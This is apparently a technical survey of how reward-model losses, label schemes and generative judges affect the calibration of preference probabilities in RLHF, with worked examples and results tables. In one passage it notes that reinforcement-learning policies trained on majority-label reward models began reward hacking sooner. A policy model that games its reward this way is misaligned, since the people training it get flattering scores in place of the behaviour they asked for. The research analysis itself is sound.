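| Loss | Elicited quantity | Optimal gap $d$ | Sigmoid reads | Correct link to $p^*$ |
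|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, $-\log\sigma(g)$ | log odds of $p^*$ | 0.85 | 0.70 | $\sigma(d)$ |
| Gaussian, $-\log\Phi(g)$ | $\Phi^{-1}(p^*)$ | 0.52 | 0.63 | $\Phi(d)$ |
| Constant margin, $-\log\sigma(g - 1)$ | increasing function of $p^*$ | 1.43 | 0.81 | $\frac{\sigma(1+d)}{\sigma(1+d)+\sigma(1-d)}$ |
| Margin set by pair, here 3 | function of $p^*$ and the margin | 3.29 | 0.96 | same, with the pair's margin in place of 1 |
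| Hinge, $\max(0, 1 - g)$ | which response the majority prefers | 1.00 | 0.73 | none |
| Squared, $(g - 1)^2$ | $2p^* - 1$ | 0.40 | 0.60 | $(1 + d)/2$ |
| Bradley-Terry, labels 0.9 and 0.1 | log odds of $0.1 + 0.8p^*$ | 0.66 | 0.66 | $(\sigma(d) - 0.1)/0.8$ |
| Bradley-Terry, weight set by pair | log odds of $p^*$ | 0.85 | 0.70 | $\sigma(d)$ |
| Bradley-Terry, weight 1 for majority votes and 3 for minority votes | log odds of the weighted vote | −0.25 | 0.44 | none, unless both weights are known |
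| Bradley-Terry with likelihood offset $M$ | log odds of $p^*$, plus $M$ | $0.85 + M$ | varies | $\sigma(d - M)$ |
| No logarithm, $\sigma(-g)$ | which response the majority prefers | infinite | 1.00 | none |
| Separate win-or-lose classifier | each response's average win rate | varies | varies | none from the gap alone |

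## Why a proper loss can still give wrong probabilities

The proof that Bradley-Terry training elicits $p^*$ assumes that each label is one rater's vote, that the model can represent any set of probabilities, that data are unlimited, and that training reaches the minimum of the loss. All four can fail at once for a reward model. Each failure causes a different kind of error, and a remedy for one often doesn't fix the others.

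### Majority labels

A strictly proper loss elicits the probability of the label in the training data, whatever that label means. Many datasets collect several votes per pair and keep only the winner, which is how five raters turn a $p^*$ of 0.7 into 0.84. Hiring more raters makes the distortion worse:

| Raters per pair | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicited probability | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
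| Optimal score gap | 0.85 | 1.29 | 1.64 | 2.21 | 4.03 |

*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) shows that, in general, a linear classifier fitted to majority labels still points in the right direction, but its scores are too large by a factor that grows like $\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of raters. This growth can be seen in a near-even pair with log odds $d$, where $p^*$ is about $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{d}{4}$ and the favourite's share of $m$ votes has a standard deviation of about $\frac{1}{2\sqrt{m}}$. The favourite's expected share is therefore about $\frac{\sqrt{m}\,d}{2}$ standard deviations above one half, so quadrupling the number of raters has roughly the same effect on the majority as doubling $d$.

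If every pair had exactly five independent votes, majority voting would be another case of a wrong link. Each majority probability would correspond to a single $p^*$ (0.84 to 0.7, for example), so a developer could convert one into the other. No single conversion works when the number of votes varies from pair to pair or nobody recorded it.

### Is the Bradley-Terry loss to blame?

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that the Bradley-Terry loss collapses preferences of 0.51 and 0.99 onto the same hard label and so degrades calibration. They say that strictly proper scoring rules, "in particular the Brier score", preserve the annotators' confidence. The paper offers no experiment to support this.

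But the Bradley-Terry loss is the log score, which is strictly proper too. Given a label of 0.51, it is lowest at $\sigma(d) = 0.51$. The collapse happens earlier, when somebody rounds 0.51 up to 1. After that, the Brier score cannot recover the lost information either. For a pair with $p^* = 0.7$:

| Label | Bradley-Terry optimum | Brier optimum |
|---|---|---|
| One rater's vote | 0.70 | 0.70 |
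| Share of five votes | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Majority of five votes | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| AI judge's confidence of 0.7, rounded to a verdict | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In fairness to Hahami and colleagues, the usual code for the Bradley-Terry loss takes a "chosen" and a "rejected" response, with no input for a vote share, so in practice using the loss usually means rounding the vote share. They suggest asking an AI judge for a confidence score, which avoids the rounding. But a model trained on those scores learns the judge's stated confidence, which equals $p^*$ only if the judge is honest.

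### Preferences that a single score cannot represent

Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 80% of the time. In a Bradley-Terry model, the three score gaps around this loop must sum to zero. The expected log loss is the same convex function of the gap for each pair, so by Jensen's inequality the total is lowest when every gap is zero. The fitted model therefore predicts 0.5 for every pair. It is perfectly calibrated if the responses appear in random order, but each prediction is off by 0.3. Its log loss is 0.69, while a model that predicted the true probabilities would get 0.50. More data would not help, and neither would switching to the Brier score, which has the same best fit here.

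Group preferences can form a cycle even when every rater is consistent. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) uses Condorcet's example, in which three people with consistent rankings (ABC, BCA and CAB) produce a group that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A by two to one. But consistent raters can't produce a cycle in which 80% of them hold each preference. Any one ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences, so among consistent raters the three percentages add up to at most 200, and this cycle needs 240. At least some raters must be changing their criteria from one comparison to the next.

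Bradley-Terry can give wrong probabilities even when preferences contain no cycle. According to *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026), it can fit the observed log odds exactly only if they sum to zero around every loop, and preferences with a clear order can still violate this condition. Suppose people prefer A to B 70% of the time, B to C 70% and A to C 75%. Given the first two preferences, Bradley-Terry requires the third to be 84.5%. With equal data on each pair, the best fit gives 66%, 66% and 79%. This model is dishonest and miscalibrated, although it has reached the global minimum of a strictly proper loss over the scores available to it.

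The same work suggests a reason to expect such failures. If raters notice different features in different comparisons, their log odds will generally fail the loop test, and the fitted scores can even reverse the ranking the raters would reach after careful thought. If raters instead apply the same habit in every comparison, such as favouring familiar formats or concise answers, their log odds pass the test and Bradley-Terry reproduces the habit exactly. The fitted probabilities then accurately describe how people vote, even if those votes are poor judgments.

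Restricted models can be miscalibrated outside preference learning too. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) quotes the user guide of the machine-learning library scikit-learn as saying that logistic regression is well calibrated by default because it optimises log loss. The paper's counterexample has one input $x$ and two equally common classes, one spread evenly over $[-3, 1]$ and the other over $[-1, 3]$. Between −1 and 1 the true probability is 0.5, and outside that range it is 0 or 1. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-curve to these steps. The curve with the lowest log loss is about $\sigma(1.45x)$, so where the model's prediction is 75%, the outcome occurs half the time. The constant prediction 0.5 belongs to the same family and is perfectly calibrated, but its loss is higher.

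One way to remove the restriction is to score pairs instead of single responses. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) gives each response a vector and computes a pair score $s(y_1, y_2)$ from the two vectors. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) explains that the score is skew-symmetric, so swapping the responses flips its sign. For example, if A, B and C are evenly spaced around a circle and the score is the cross product of two vectors, all three scores around the cycle are equal and positive. A radius of about 1.26 makes each score 1.39, which the sigmoid converts to 0.80. On cyclic comparisons built from a public preference dataset, models of this kind predicted human choices better than Bradley-Terry models did, as expected, because any fixed ranking gets at least one comparison wrong in every cycle. The drawback is that a response no longer has its own reward for a policy to maximise.

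### One label per pair

Strict propriety concerns expected loss, but training minimises the average loss on the collected votes. With one vote per pair, the observed frequency is 0 or 1. A model flexible enough to treat each pair separately can lower its training loss $-\log\sigma(g)$ by widening the gap $g$ in favour of the chosen response, however large $g$ already is.

Suppose a reward model has memorised one vote on each of many pairs with $p^* = 0.7$, and assigns a reward gap of 5 in favour of whichever response the rater chose. Its training loss is 0.007, against 0.61 for a model that predicts $p^*$. A second vote on the same pairs would agree with the first only 58% of the time ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$), so on the second votes the memorising model's loss would rise to about 2.1, while the other model's would stay at 0.61.

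Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, give an example in which only one pair of responses has too little data. Response 1 has a true reward of 1, and responses 2 and 3 have rewards of 0. The dataset compares 1 with 2 a thousand times but compares 1 with 3 only once. If response 1 wins that single comparison, which happens with probability 0.73, the fitted gap between 1 and 3 goes to plus infinity. If it loses, the gap goes to minus infinity, and response 3 appears to be the best of the three even though it is no better than response 2. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for any dataset size above 500 comparisons, there is a problem of this kind in which the test loss is arbitrarily high with probability at least 0.09.

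They call the root cause the inadequacy of cross-entropy for unevenly covered data. But the Brier score would also push the gap to infinity, because $(1 - \sigma(g))^2$ keeps falling as $g$ grows. When the model already gives the observed choice a probability of 99%, the slope of the log loss with respect to the gap is 0.01 and that of the Brier score is 0.0002. A model trained on the Brier score for a limited time may therefore end up with less extreme probabilities, which is a better argument for the Brier score than the one about hard labels. Training on the Brier score also corrects confident mistakes more slowly. If the model gives the observed choice only 1%, the slopes are 0.99 for the log loss and 0.02 for the Brier score.

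Real reward models share parameters across pairs, so they do not memorise everything at once, but they still overfit quickly. Zhu and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT, which found that a reward model's test loss can get worse after a single pass through the data. A common response is to stop after one pass. Zhu and colleagues instead update the labels as well as the model, repeatedly moving each hard label towards the model's current prediction. In a simplified setting with a separate score for each response, they show that this method learns the true probabilities for pairs with many comparisons and largely ignores pairs with few, whose predictions stay near their starting values. This caution is sensible, but the starting values carry no information about $p^*$.

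### Training that stops short of the optimum

Training a large network rarely reaches the global minimum, so Błasiok and colleagues study what a proper loss guarantees short of it. They consider corrections that replace each reported probability $q$ with $\kappa(q)$, where the function $\kappa$ doesn't use the input. For any strictly proper loss, a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no such correction lowers its expected loss. This is because if the outcome frequency $c(q)$ differs from $q$ for some reports, replacing $q$ with $c(q)$ lowers the loss. If it never differs, $q$ is already the best report for the inputs that receive it.

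Their main theorem is a version of this for models that are only approximately calibrated. It allows only gentle corrections, in which the adjustment $\kappa(q) - q$ changes no faster than $q$ itself. Define the *post-processing gap* as the largest possible improvement in Brier score,

$$\text{pGap} = \mathbb{E}(q - z)^2 - \min_\kappa \mathbb{E}(\kappa(q) - z)^2,$$

and the *smooth calibration error* (smCE) as the largest value of $\mathbb{E}[(z - q)\,\eta(q)]$ over functions $\eta$ that stay between −1 and 1 and have slope at most 1. This error avoids the arbitrary bins of ECE. The theorem states that

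$$\text{smCE}^2 \le \text{pGap} \le 2\,\text{smCE}.$$

For example, take pairs where the first answer is preferred with probability $p^* = 0.7$, and suppose the model always reports 0.9. Its smooth calibration error is 0.2. Subtracting 0.2 from every report lowers the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.21, so the post-processing gap is 0.04, which equals the lower bound. A similar theorem holds for the log score if the corrections apply to the log odds instead of the probability. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) extends the equivalence to language models, where a correction reweights groups of answers with the same meaning.

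A model can therefore be far from $p^*$ and still be calibrated, provided that training has already made the easy improvements. Błasiok and colleagues think this is why many modern networks are calibrated. A few extra layers can implement a gentle correction, so a well-trained deep network has probably made it already. They prove a version of this for training with a complexity penalty. If the family of models includes all gently corrected versions of its members, and a correction raises the penalty by at most $\lambda$, then the model with the lowest penalized loss has a smooth calibration error of at most $\sqrt{\lambda}$.

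For reward models, the theorem guarantees calibration but not honesty, since a model that looks only at response length can be calibrated. The theorem also applies to test loss, not training loss. The memorising model has almost no training loss left to remove, but shrinking its reward gaps would greatly reduce its test loss. Błasiok and colleagues use this difference between training and test loss to explain why older image classifiers, which fitted small datasets perfectly, were poorly calibrated, while models trained on massive datasets are better calibrated. Reward models fitted to ten thousand preference pairs may resemble the older classifiers more.

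Pairwise scores create a further problem, because an extra layer on a Bradley-Terry model changes each response's score, whereas the correction has to change the gap between two scores. The only function of the gap that is always a difference of transformed scores is multiplication by a constant. Training can therefore find the right overall scale but not, in general, a curved correction. In the example with 70%, 70% and 75%, the model gives 66%, 66% and 79%, and no rescaling improves it. A developer can fix this after training by fitting a curve of observed frequency against score gap on held-out votes. The curve would map 66% to 70% and 79% to 75%, which makes the model honest in this small example, but in a larger dataset it would only make the model calibrated.

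### Training on vote shares

If majority labels are to blame for overconfidence, then keeping the Bradley-Terry loss and changing only the labels should improve the probabilities. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, ran this comparison. (This is not the team behind ChARM.) They trained Llama models on four datasets with several votes per pair, once on the vote shares and once on the majority label, and tested them on two separate benchmarks, RewardBench and PPE-P. The Brier scores for the 1-billion-parameter model were:

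| Training data | RewardBench, shares | RewardBench, majority | PPE-P, shares | PPE-P, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | **0.264** | 0.310 | **0.248** | 0.288 |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.204 | **0.198** | 0.241 | 0.241 |
| HelpSteer3 | **0.222** | 0.252 | **0.276** | 0.291 |
| PersonalLLM | **0.239** | 0.270 | **0.262** | 0.310 |

(Bold marks the lower score where the two differ.)

Vote shares gave clearly better scores on every benchmark except HelpSteer2. The 8-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, with shares well ahead on MultiPref and mixed results on HelpSteer2. So the choice of labels matters even when the loss stays the same. But the scores are poor in absolute terms, and several of these models do worse than the 0.25 they would get by always reporting 0.5. The benchmarks also contain different pairs from the training data, so the scores reflect both the labels and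 the change in test population.

Majority labels sometimes gave higher accuracy despite a worse Brier score. On RewardBench, for example, the small model trained on MultiPref was right 58.6% of the time with majority labels and 44.7% with vote shares. The theory of Cheng and colleagues allows for this. When the model has the right form, using every vote gives better rankings and probabilities than using majority labels. When it has the wrong form, extra votes stop improving the rankings of a model trained on every vote but keep improving those of a model trained on majority labels. A developer who needs only the order of responses has some reason to prefer majority labels. Fang, Han and colleagues found that the two kinds of label performed similarly in best-of-n selection, but when they trained a policy with reinforcement learning, reward hacking began much sooner with the majority-label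 model.

Training on vote shares requires no new loss, because the sum of the log losses on $m$ separate votes equals $m$ times the log loss on their average. A developer can keep every vote as its own training example. Fang, Han and colleagues drop pairs with an even vote, which can bias the remaining vote shares. With four raters and $p^* = 0.7$, a 2–2 split happens 26% of the time, and the average vote share among the remaining cases is 0.77. A model trained on those shares is again overconfident, by half as much as one trained on the majority of five.

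The same budget can also pay for more pairs instead of more labels per pair. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) compares 5,000 prompts with ten labels each and 50,000 prompts with one label each, all labeled by an AI model. Both designs recover the preference probability in expectation under a strictly proper objective. The second includes more prompts, but a flexible model can overfit to the single label on each one.

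### Ensembles that vote

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* replaces the single reward model with several. Each reward function in the ensemble votes for the response it scores higher, and the prediction $\hat p$ is the weighted share of votes for the first response. The ensemble is "$\varepsilon$-pairwise calibrated" if

$$\mathbb{E}\,(\hat p - p^*)^2 \le \varepsilon.$$

The requirement is stronger than its name suggests. At $\varepsilon = 0$, the prediction equals $p^*$ on essentially every pair, so the model is an honest estimator, and a constant prediction of 0.5 would not qualify.

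If each annotator has a consistent ranking, a small ensemble suffices. Using the rankings of $k$ randomly chosen annotators gives an expected squared error of $p^*(1 - p^*)/k$ on a pair. This is at most $1/(4k)$, so 25 reward functions keep the expected error to at most 0.01 regardless of population size. But nobody observes complete rankings, and finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard even for a single prompt with every $p^*$ known. The paper also proves that one can remove extreme reward functions without losing much calibration, but the bound is loose where people disagree a lot. If people split 70–30 on every pair, even the most mainstream reward function disagrees with a random person 30% of the time, and a reward function must disagree more than 60% of the time to count as an outlier.

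The method adds one reward model at a time. Each new model trains with squared error to predict the difference between the observed vote share and the current ensemble's prediction, and the method then readjusts all the weights. On four datasets, ensembles of two to four models had lower error on held-out prompts than any single deterministic reward function could achieve, and the gains tapered off at around six models.

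That benchmark is easier to beat than it sounds, because a deterministic reward function outputs only 0 or 1, so its squared error on a 70–30 pair is at least 0.09. A single Bradley-Terry model can output 0.7 and have no error. The experiment therefore does not show that ensembles give better probabilities than one model trained on vote shares. Their clearer advantage is that they can represent some cyclic preferences that Bradley-Terry cannot. Three reward functions reproduce Condorcet's two-to-one cycle exactly, while Bradley-Terry gives 0.5. On the 80% cycle, an ensemble can reach at most 67%, because each member has a consistent ranking. Each member is also an ordinary reward function, so a developer can train a separate policy on each one instead of a single policy for everybody.

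### Learning how strong a preference is

Most datasets have only one vote per pair, so there are no vote shares to recover. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) instead uses other signals of preference strength, such as how long the annotator took. People tend to decide faster when their preference is stronger, but some people read faster than others. ResponseRank therefore compares times only within groups, such as one annotator's comparisons, and uses only the order of the times.

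Within a group, let $g_1, \dots, g_k$ be the score gaps in favour of the chosen responses, with the apparently strongest preference first. The loss is

$$-\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log \frac{e^{g_j}}{1 + e^{g_j} + \dots + e^{g_k}}.$$

The 1 in the denominator represents an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero that is always ranked last, so the loss penalizes the model if a chosen response scores below the rejected one. For a group of one comparison, the formula reduces to $-\log\sigma(g)$, the Bradley-Terry loss.

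For larger groups, the sigmoid no longer converts gaps to the right probabilities. Take groups of two pairs, both with $p^* = 0.7$, and suppose the times are pure noise. The optimal gap falls from 0.85 to 0.53, so the sigmoid gives 0.63 instead of 0.7. Informative times change the gaps in other ways. Kaufmann and colleagues do not claim to recover probabilities. They measure success by the correlation between true and predicted gap sizes, which ignores scale. A model can therefore score perfectly and still give the wrong probability for every pair. Anyone who wants $p^*$ from such a model would have to recalibrate it on held-out votes.

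With simulated response times, ResponseRank matched Bradley-Terry using 61–83% of the data. Real response times performed poorly on MultiPref, perhaps because they included the time annotators spent rating preference strength and writing justifications. Annotators' statements that a preference was "slight" or "clear" added 0.6 percentage points on the benchmark RewardBench 2, which was not statistically significant. Agreement among the four annotators of each pair added 3.0 points, and the method then needed about 30% fewer pairs to match Bradley-Terry. But agreement is the vote share in another form, and the Bradley-Terry baseline was not trained on it. A baseline trained on the vote shares would show how much of the 3.0 points comes from the ranking loss and how much from the extra votes.

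## Generative judges trained to imitate verdicts

A *generative reward model* is a language model that reads a prompt and two responses and writes a verdict, either as a single letter or as reasoning that ends in a letter. If it writes only the letter, ordinary language-model training elicits $p^*$ under weaker assumptions than Bradley-Terry makes. If it reasons first, the probability of the letter after that reasoning tends to be nearly 0 or 1, so recovering $p^*$ takes many samples.

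### A probability from one token

*GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model to read a question and two responses, then return "A" if the first response is better and "B" if the second is. The model gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary a number called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The training loss is the usual one for language models, the negative log-probability of the correct next token, which here is the letter matching the annotator's choice.

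This loss is again the log score, so it is strictly proper. For a pair with $p^* = 0.7$, its minimum is at $\pi(\text{A}) = 0.7$ and $\pi(\text{B}) = 0.3$, with zero probability on every other token.

Real models leave some probability on other spellings of the verdict, such as a lower-case letter. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives the usual remedy, which is to add up the tokens that express each verdict and rescale:

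$$q = \frac{\sum_{v \in V_A} \pi(v)}{\sum_{v \in V_A} \pi(v) + \sum_{v \in V_B} \pi(v)}.$$

This requires access to the token probabilities. Some commercial services report only the 20 most likely tokens, so the list can omit an unlikely verdict. When it does, the formula returns exactly 0 or 1.

With one token per verdict, the formula reduces to $q = \sigma(Z_A - Z_B)$, where $Z_A$ and $Z_B$ are the two logits. Wang, Gan and colleagues conclude that they are optimising a Bradley-Terry loss, plus a regularisation term from label smoothing. The formula is the same, but it no longer carries the Bradley-Terry assumption that each response has a fixed score. A scalar model scores each response separately, whereas both logits here are computed from the two responses together. The log odds around a loop of comparisons therefore don't have to sum to zero, so a generative model can fit cyclic preferences.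 Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, call the objective "strictly more general" for this reason.

So far, the evidence that this helps is about accuracy. Wang, Gan and colleagues trained a scalar model and a generative model on the same preference data. The scalar model was more accurate on 1,000 held-out pairs from the same source, but the generative model was more accurate on 3,000 pairs from a different benchmark. Mahan and colleagues found that the two kinds of model were about equally accurate on familiar data (73–74%) and that the generative model was more accurate on unfamiliar data. Neither comparison tests whether the models' probabilities are right.

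### Two orders, two probabilities

In a Bradley-Terry model, swapping the responses flips the sign of the score gap, so the two probabilities always sum to one. In a generative model, swapping them produces a different prompt. Let $a$ be the probability of "A" when $y_1$ comes first, and $b$ the probability of "B" when $y_1$ comes second. Both estimate $p^*$, but nothing in the architecture makes them equal. If the model favours the response that comes first, which is called *position bias*, $a$ is too high and $b$ is too low.

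A strictly proper loss drives both numbers to $p^*$ only if the preferred response is equally likely to come first or second in the training data. Wang, Gan and colleagues write their loss as the negative log-probability of "A", with the preferred response always first. A model could minimise this loss, as written, by answering "A" to everything.

The usual repair is to query the model in both orders and report

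$$q = \frac{a + b}{2}.$$

Reversing the roles of the responses now gives exactly $1 - q$. The average also has a Brier score and a log score at least as good as one would expect from picking an order at random, because both losses are convex in the reported probability. But consistency is not honesty. Suppose position bias adds a constant to the log odds of the first slot and $p^* = 0.7$:

| Bias towards first slot (log odds) | $a$ | $b$ | Average probability | Average log odds, converted back |
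|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.70 |

Averaging the probabilities pulls the estimate towards 0.5, whereas averaging the log odds would remove this bias completely. If the bias instead added a fixed amount to the probability, averaging the probabilities would be the right correction. A developer can tell which applies by plotting $a$ against $b$ on a few thousand pairs.

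The result also depends on whether one averages before or after taking a verdict. Suppose $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.3$. Taking a verdict from each order gives each response one vote, so they tie, while averaging first gives 0.6 and a win for $y_1$. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) measured the difference with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model not specially trained as a judge. On RewardBench, averaging before taking the most likely verdict raised accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1%. It also raised the squared error from 0.240 to 0.265, because the method now gave a confident verdict on pairs where the two orders disagreed. Using the mean of the distribution instead of the most likely verdict gave about the same accuracy (73.2%) with a lower error of 0.222.

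Another option, which uses less compute, is to put the responses in random order and query once. This removes the bias on average across many queries, but each reward still contains it as noise.

### What reasoning does to the verdict

Developers let judges reason because it often makes them more accurate. Mahan and colleagues prompted an untrained Llama model to judge pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset, and accuracy rose from 52% to 68% when the model reasoned first and voted over 32 samples. But training a judge to reason requires examples of reasoning, and preference datasets usually contain only labels. The common solution is to have a language model write a *rationale*, an argument for the known label. Mahan and colleagues either give the model the label and ask it to reason backwards, or let it reason freely and keep only the rationales that reach the label. In *Generative Verifiers*,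 Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) train judges of mathematical solutions. They show the rationale-writing model a reference solution, then discard rationales whose conclusion contradicts the known answer.

Training on a rationale $J$ followed by a verdict $v$ uses the loss

$$-\log \pi(J \mid x, y_1, y_2) - \log \pi(v \mid x, y_1, y_2, J).$$

The second term is strictly proper, but it elicits the probability of the verdict *given the rationale*. If every rationale was written to fit its label, the rationale reveals the label. After an argument that the second response misreads the question, the next token is almost certainly "B", so the true conditional probability of that token is close to 1. The collapse therefore comes from estimating this conditional probability correctly, when the quantity we want is the probability of the verdict without conditioning on the rationale. Better optimisation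 makes the collapse more complete.

The information about $p^*$ is now in the first term. If each annotator's vote comes with one rationale, 70% of the rationales for a 70–30 pair argue for the first response, and a model that imitates them perfectly does the same. The two terms add up to the log score of the whole text, which is strictly proper for the joint distribution of rationales and verdicts. At the optimum,

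$$\sum_J \pi(J \mid x, y_1, y_2)\, \pi(\text{A} \mid x, y_1, y_2, J) = p^*.$$

The preference probability is the average verdict over all the rationales the model might write.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, document the collapse in a trained judge. They used HelpSteer3, a dataset in which human annotators explain their judgments, and trained a model to write an explanation of a single response and then a quality label. The probability of the positive label was distributed as follows:

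| Probability of positive label | Below 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.9 | Above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of responses | 42.3% | 11.7% | 46.0% |

Their explanation for this is that the reasoning had already determined the label. The table alone does not prove it, since a set of clearly good and clearly bad responses would produce the same results.

Wang, Zhang and Choi isolate the effect of reasoning by comparing the same judges with and without it. For GPT-4o choosing between two responses on RewardBench, the average standard deviation of the verdict fell from 0.065 without reasoning to 0.002 with it. For the Llama model it fell from 0.318 to 0.215. An honest verdict on a 70–30 pair has a standard deviation of 0.46, so GPT-4o was already close to certain without reasoning. Neither judge had learned from rationales fitted to labels, so fitted rationales are not the only cause of collapse, and any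 argument that ends in a clear conclusion will produce it.

Dropping the reasoning helps some judges and hurts others. In the same experiments, judges that scored responses on a numerical scale were more accurate without reasoning in 30 of 40 cases. But when choosing directly between two responses, the smaller models were less accurate without it. The Llama model's RewardBench accuracy, for example, fell from 74.2% to 68.6%. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) also found that removing the explanation made most judges less consistent, although a few of the strongest held steady or improved slightly on hard cases.

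### Averaging over rationales

Zhang and colleagues estimate the average by sampling $K$ rationales and averaging the verdict probability after each:

$$\hat q = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \pi(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, J_i).$$

Their judge says whether one solution is correct, so the verdicts are "Yes" and "No". They call this majority voting and use $K = 32$, but it is actually an average. This is better than a real majority vote, which would round 0.7 up to nearly 1, as majority labels do.

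With complete collapse, each rationale contributes a single 0 or 1. Even a perfect judge then has sampling error, and the expected Brier score on a 70–30 pair is $0.21(1 + 1/K)$:

| Rationales | 1 | 4 | 8 | 32 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of estimate | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Expected Brier score | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.21 |

One rationale from a perfect judge is much worse than always reporting 0.5, which scores 0.25. It takes six to do better.

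This matters less in mathematics, where a solution is either right or wrong and the goal is a near-certain verdict. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a solution that misread a problem about streaming subscriptions received an average score of 0.0015 over 32 rationales. A wrong solution to a harder algebra problem averaged 0.438, so many of the rationales had missed the error. That spread shows how reliable the judge's reasoning is. It doesn't measure disagreement between people, because there is none on a proven fact.

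For preferences, the average is honest only if the judge writes rationales for each side in the right proportions. Several common training steps distort those proportions.

Filtering is the easiest to overlook. Suppose a judge argues for the first response a fraction $m$ of the time, and a developer samples a fixed number of rationales per label and keeps those that match. Across many similar pairs, the fraction of surviving rationales that favour the first response is

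$$\frac{m\,p^*}{m\,p^* + (1 - m)(1 - p^*)}.$$

A judge that starts at $m = 0.5$ moves to 0.70, which is correct. But these methods usually repeat the process, and further rounds move the judge to 0.84, 0.93 and 0.97, because each round adds the log odds of $p^*$ again. Keeping exactly one rationale per label avoids this by counting each vote once.

*Judging the Justification* (2026) samples eight judgments for each training example and ranks every judgment with the correct verdict above every one with the wrong verdict. If all eight contradict the label, it drops the example. When all eight judgments on a pair side with the majority of annotators, this removes the labels of those who disagreed from the training data.

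Both this method and one version of Mahan and colleagues' judge then apply DPO to the rationales, treating those that reach the label as preferred. At the optimum, this adds the log odds of $p^*$, divided by $\beta$, to the judge's original log odds. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, a judge that starts undecided on a 70–30 pair ends up choosing the first response 99.98% of the time, so sampling more verdicts can't recover the 0.7. The DPO version was nonetheless the most accurate reasoning judge in Mahan and colleagues' test on familiar data, at 73.9%. The version trained only on filtered rationales scored 67.4%, no better than the untrained model, so developers who select for accuracy would tend to choose the less honest method here.

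Sampling settings can also distort the proportions. If the judge picks a side early in its rationale, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, halving the sampling temperature changes them to 0.84 and 0.16. Wang, Zhang and Choi always took the most likely token when their judges reasoned, which produces only a single rationale favoring one side.

### Scoring and ranking in reinforcement learning

Wang, Zhu and colleagues argue that generative judges are good at ranking responses but poor at scoring them. They trained scalar and generative reward models on the same 40,500 HelpSteer3 preferences. At 3 billion parameters, the generative model clearly outperformed the scalar one on two ranking benchmarks, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. Most of that advantage disappeared when they used each model to train a policy. The generative model's reward was the probability that a response beats a reference response from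 the same policy. The resulting policy won 31.4% of comparisons on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval2, against 30.5% for the policy trained with the scalar model.

Only the generative model learned from the annotators' written explanations, so the comparison with the scalar model doesn't isolate the effect of design. The reinforcement-learning result is still surprising, because the extra information should have helped.

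Their substitute ignores the verdict probabilities and counts wins. In *self-competitive ranking*, the policy writes eight responses to a prompt, the judge compares every pair, and each response earns 0.1 per win. In *anchor-guided ranking*, each response instead faces eight fixed "anchor" responses, which a separate reference policy wrote in advance. Either method can also take the majority of eight verdicts on each comparison. With 8-billion-parameter models and a policy that reasons before answering, the results were:

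| Reward | AlpacaEval2 | ArenaHardV2 | WildBench | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 | 8.2 h |
| Verdict probability | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 | 10.5 h |
| Self-competitive | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 | 13.2 h |
| Self-competitive, 8 votes | 40.0 | 10.4 | 57.8 | 15.2 h |
| Anchor-guided | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 | 10.6 h |
| Anchor-guided, 8 votes | **41.3** | **11.2** | **59.8** | 11.8 h |

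AlpacaEval2 has 805 prompts, so each win rate has a sampling error of nearly two points. The gap between the two ranking methods is within that error, but the gain over verdict probabilities appears on all three benchmarks and also with a second policy model.

At the paper's default settings, anchors increase the number of comparisons, although the paper credits them with reducing it. Comparing eight responses with eight anchors takes 64 comparisons, while comparing all pairs of eight responses takes only 28. The shorter training time must have another cause, such as writing the anchors in advance.

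Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested whether the extra computation explained the gains by giving the probability method the same number of judge queries and averaging the probabilities over several rationales. By the argument above, this should estimate $p^*$ better than one rationale does. But the policy trained with the resulting 3-billion-parameter reward model scored 30.1% on AlpacaEval2, compared with 31.4% for a single rationale and about 36% for either ranking method.

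Counting wins is closer to averaging than this result suggests. If the judge samples one verdict against each of the eight anchors, the expected number of wins is the sum of eight preference probabilities. The reward is then an honest estimate of the response's average win rate, up to scale, whenever the judge is honest. The competing method used all its samples on one opponent. Comparing responses with eight opponents of varying quality may simply distinguish good responses better than comparing them with one opponent eight times.

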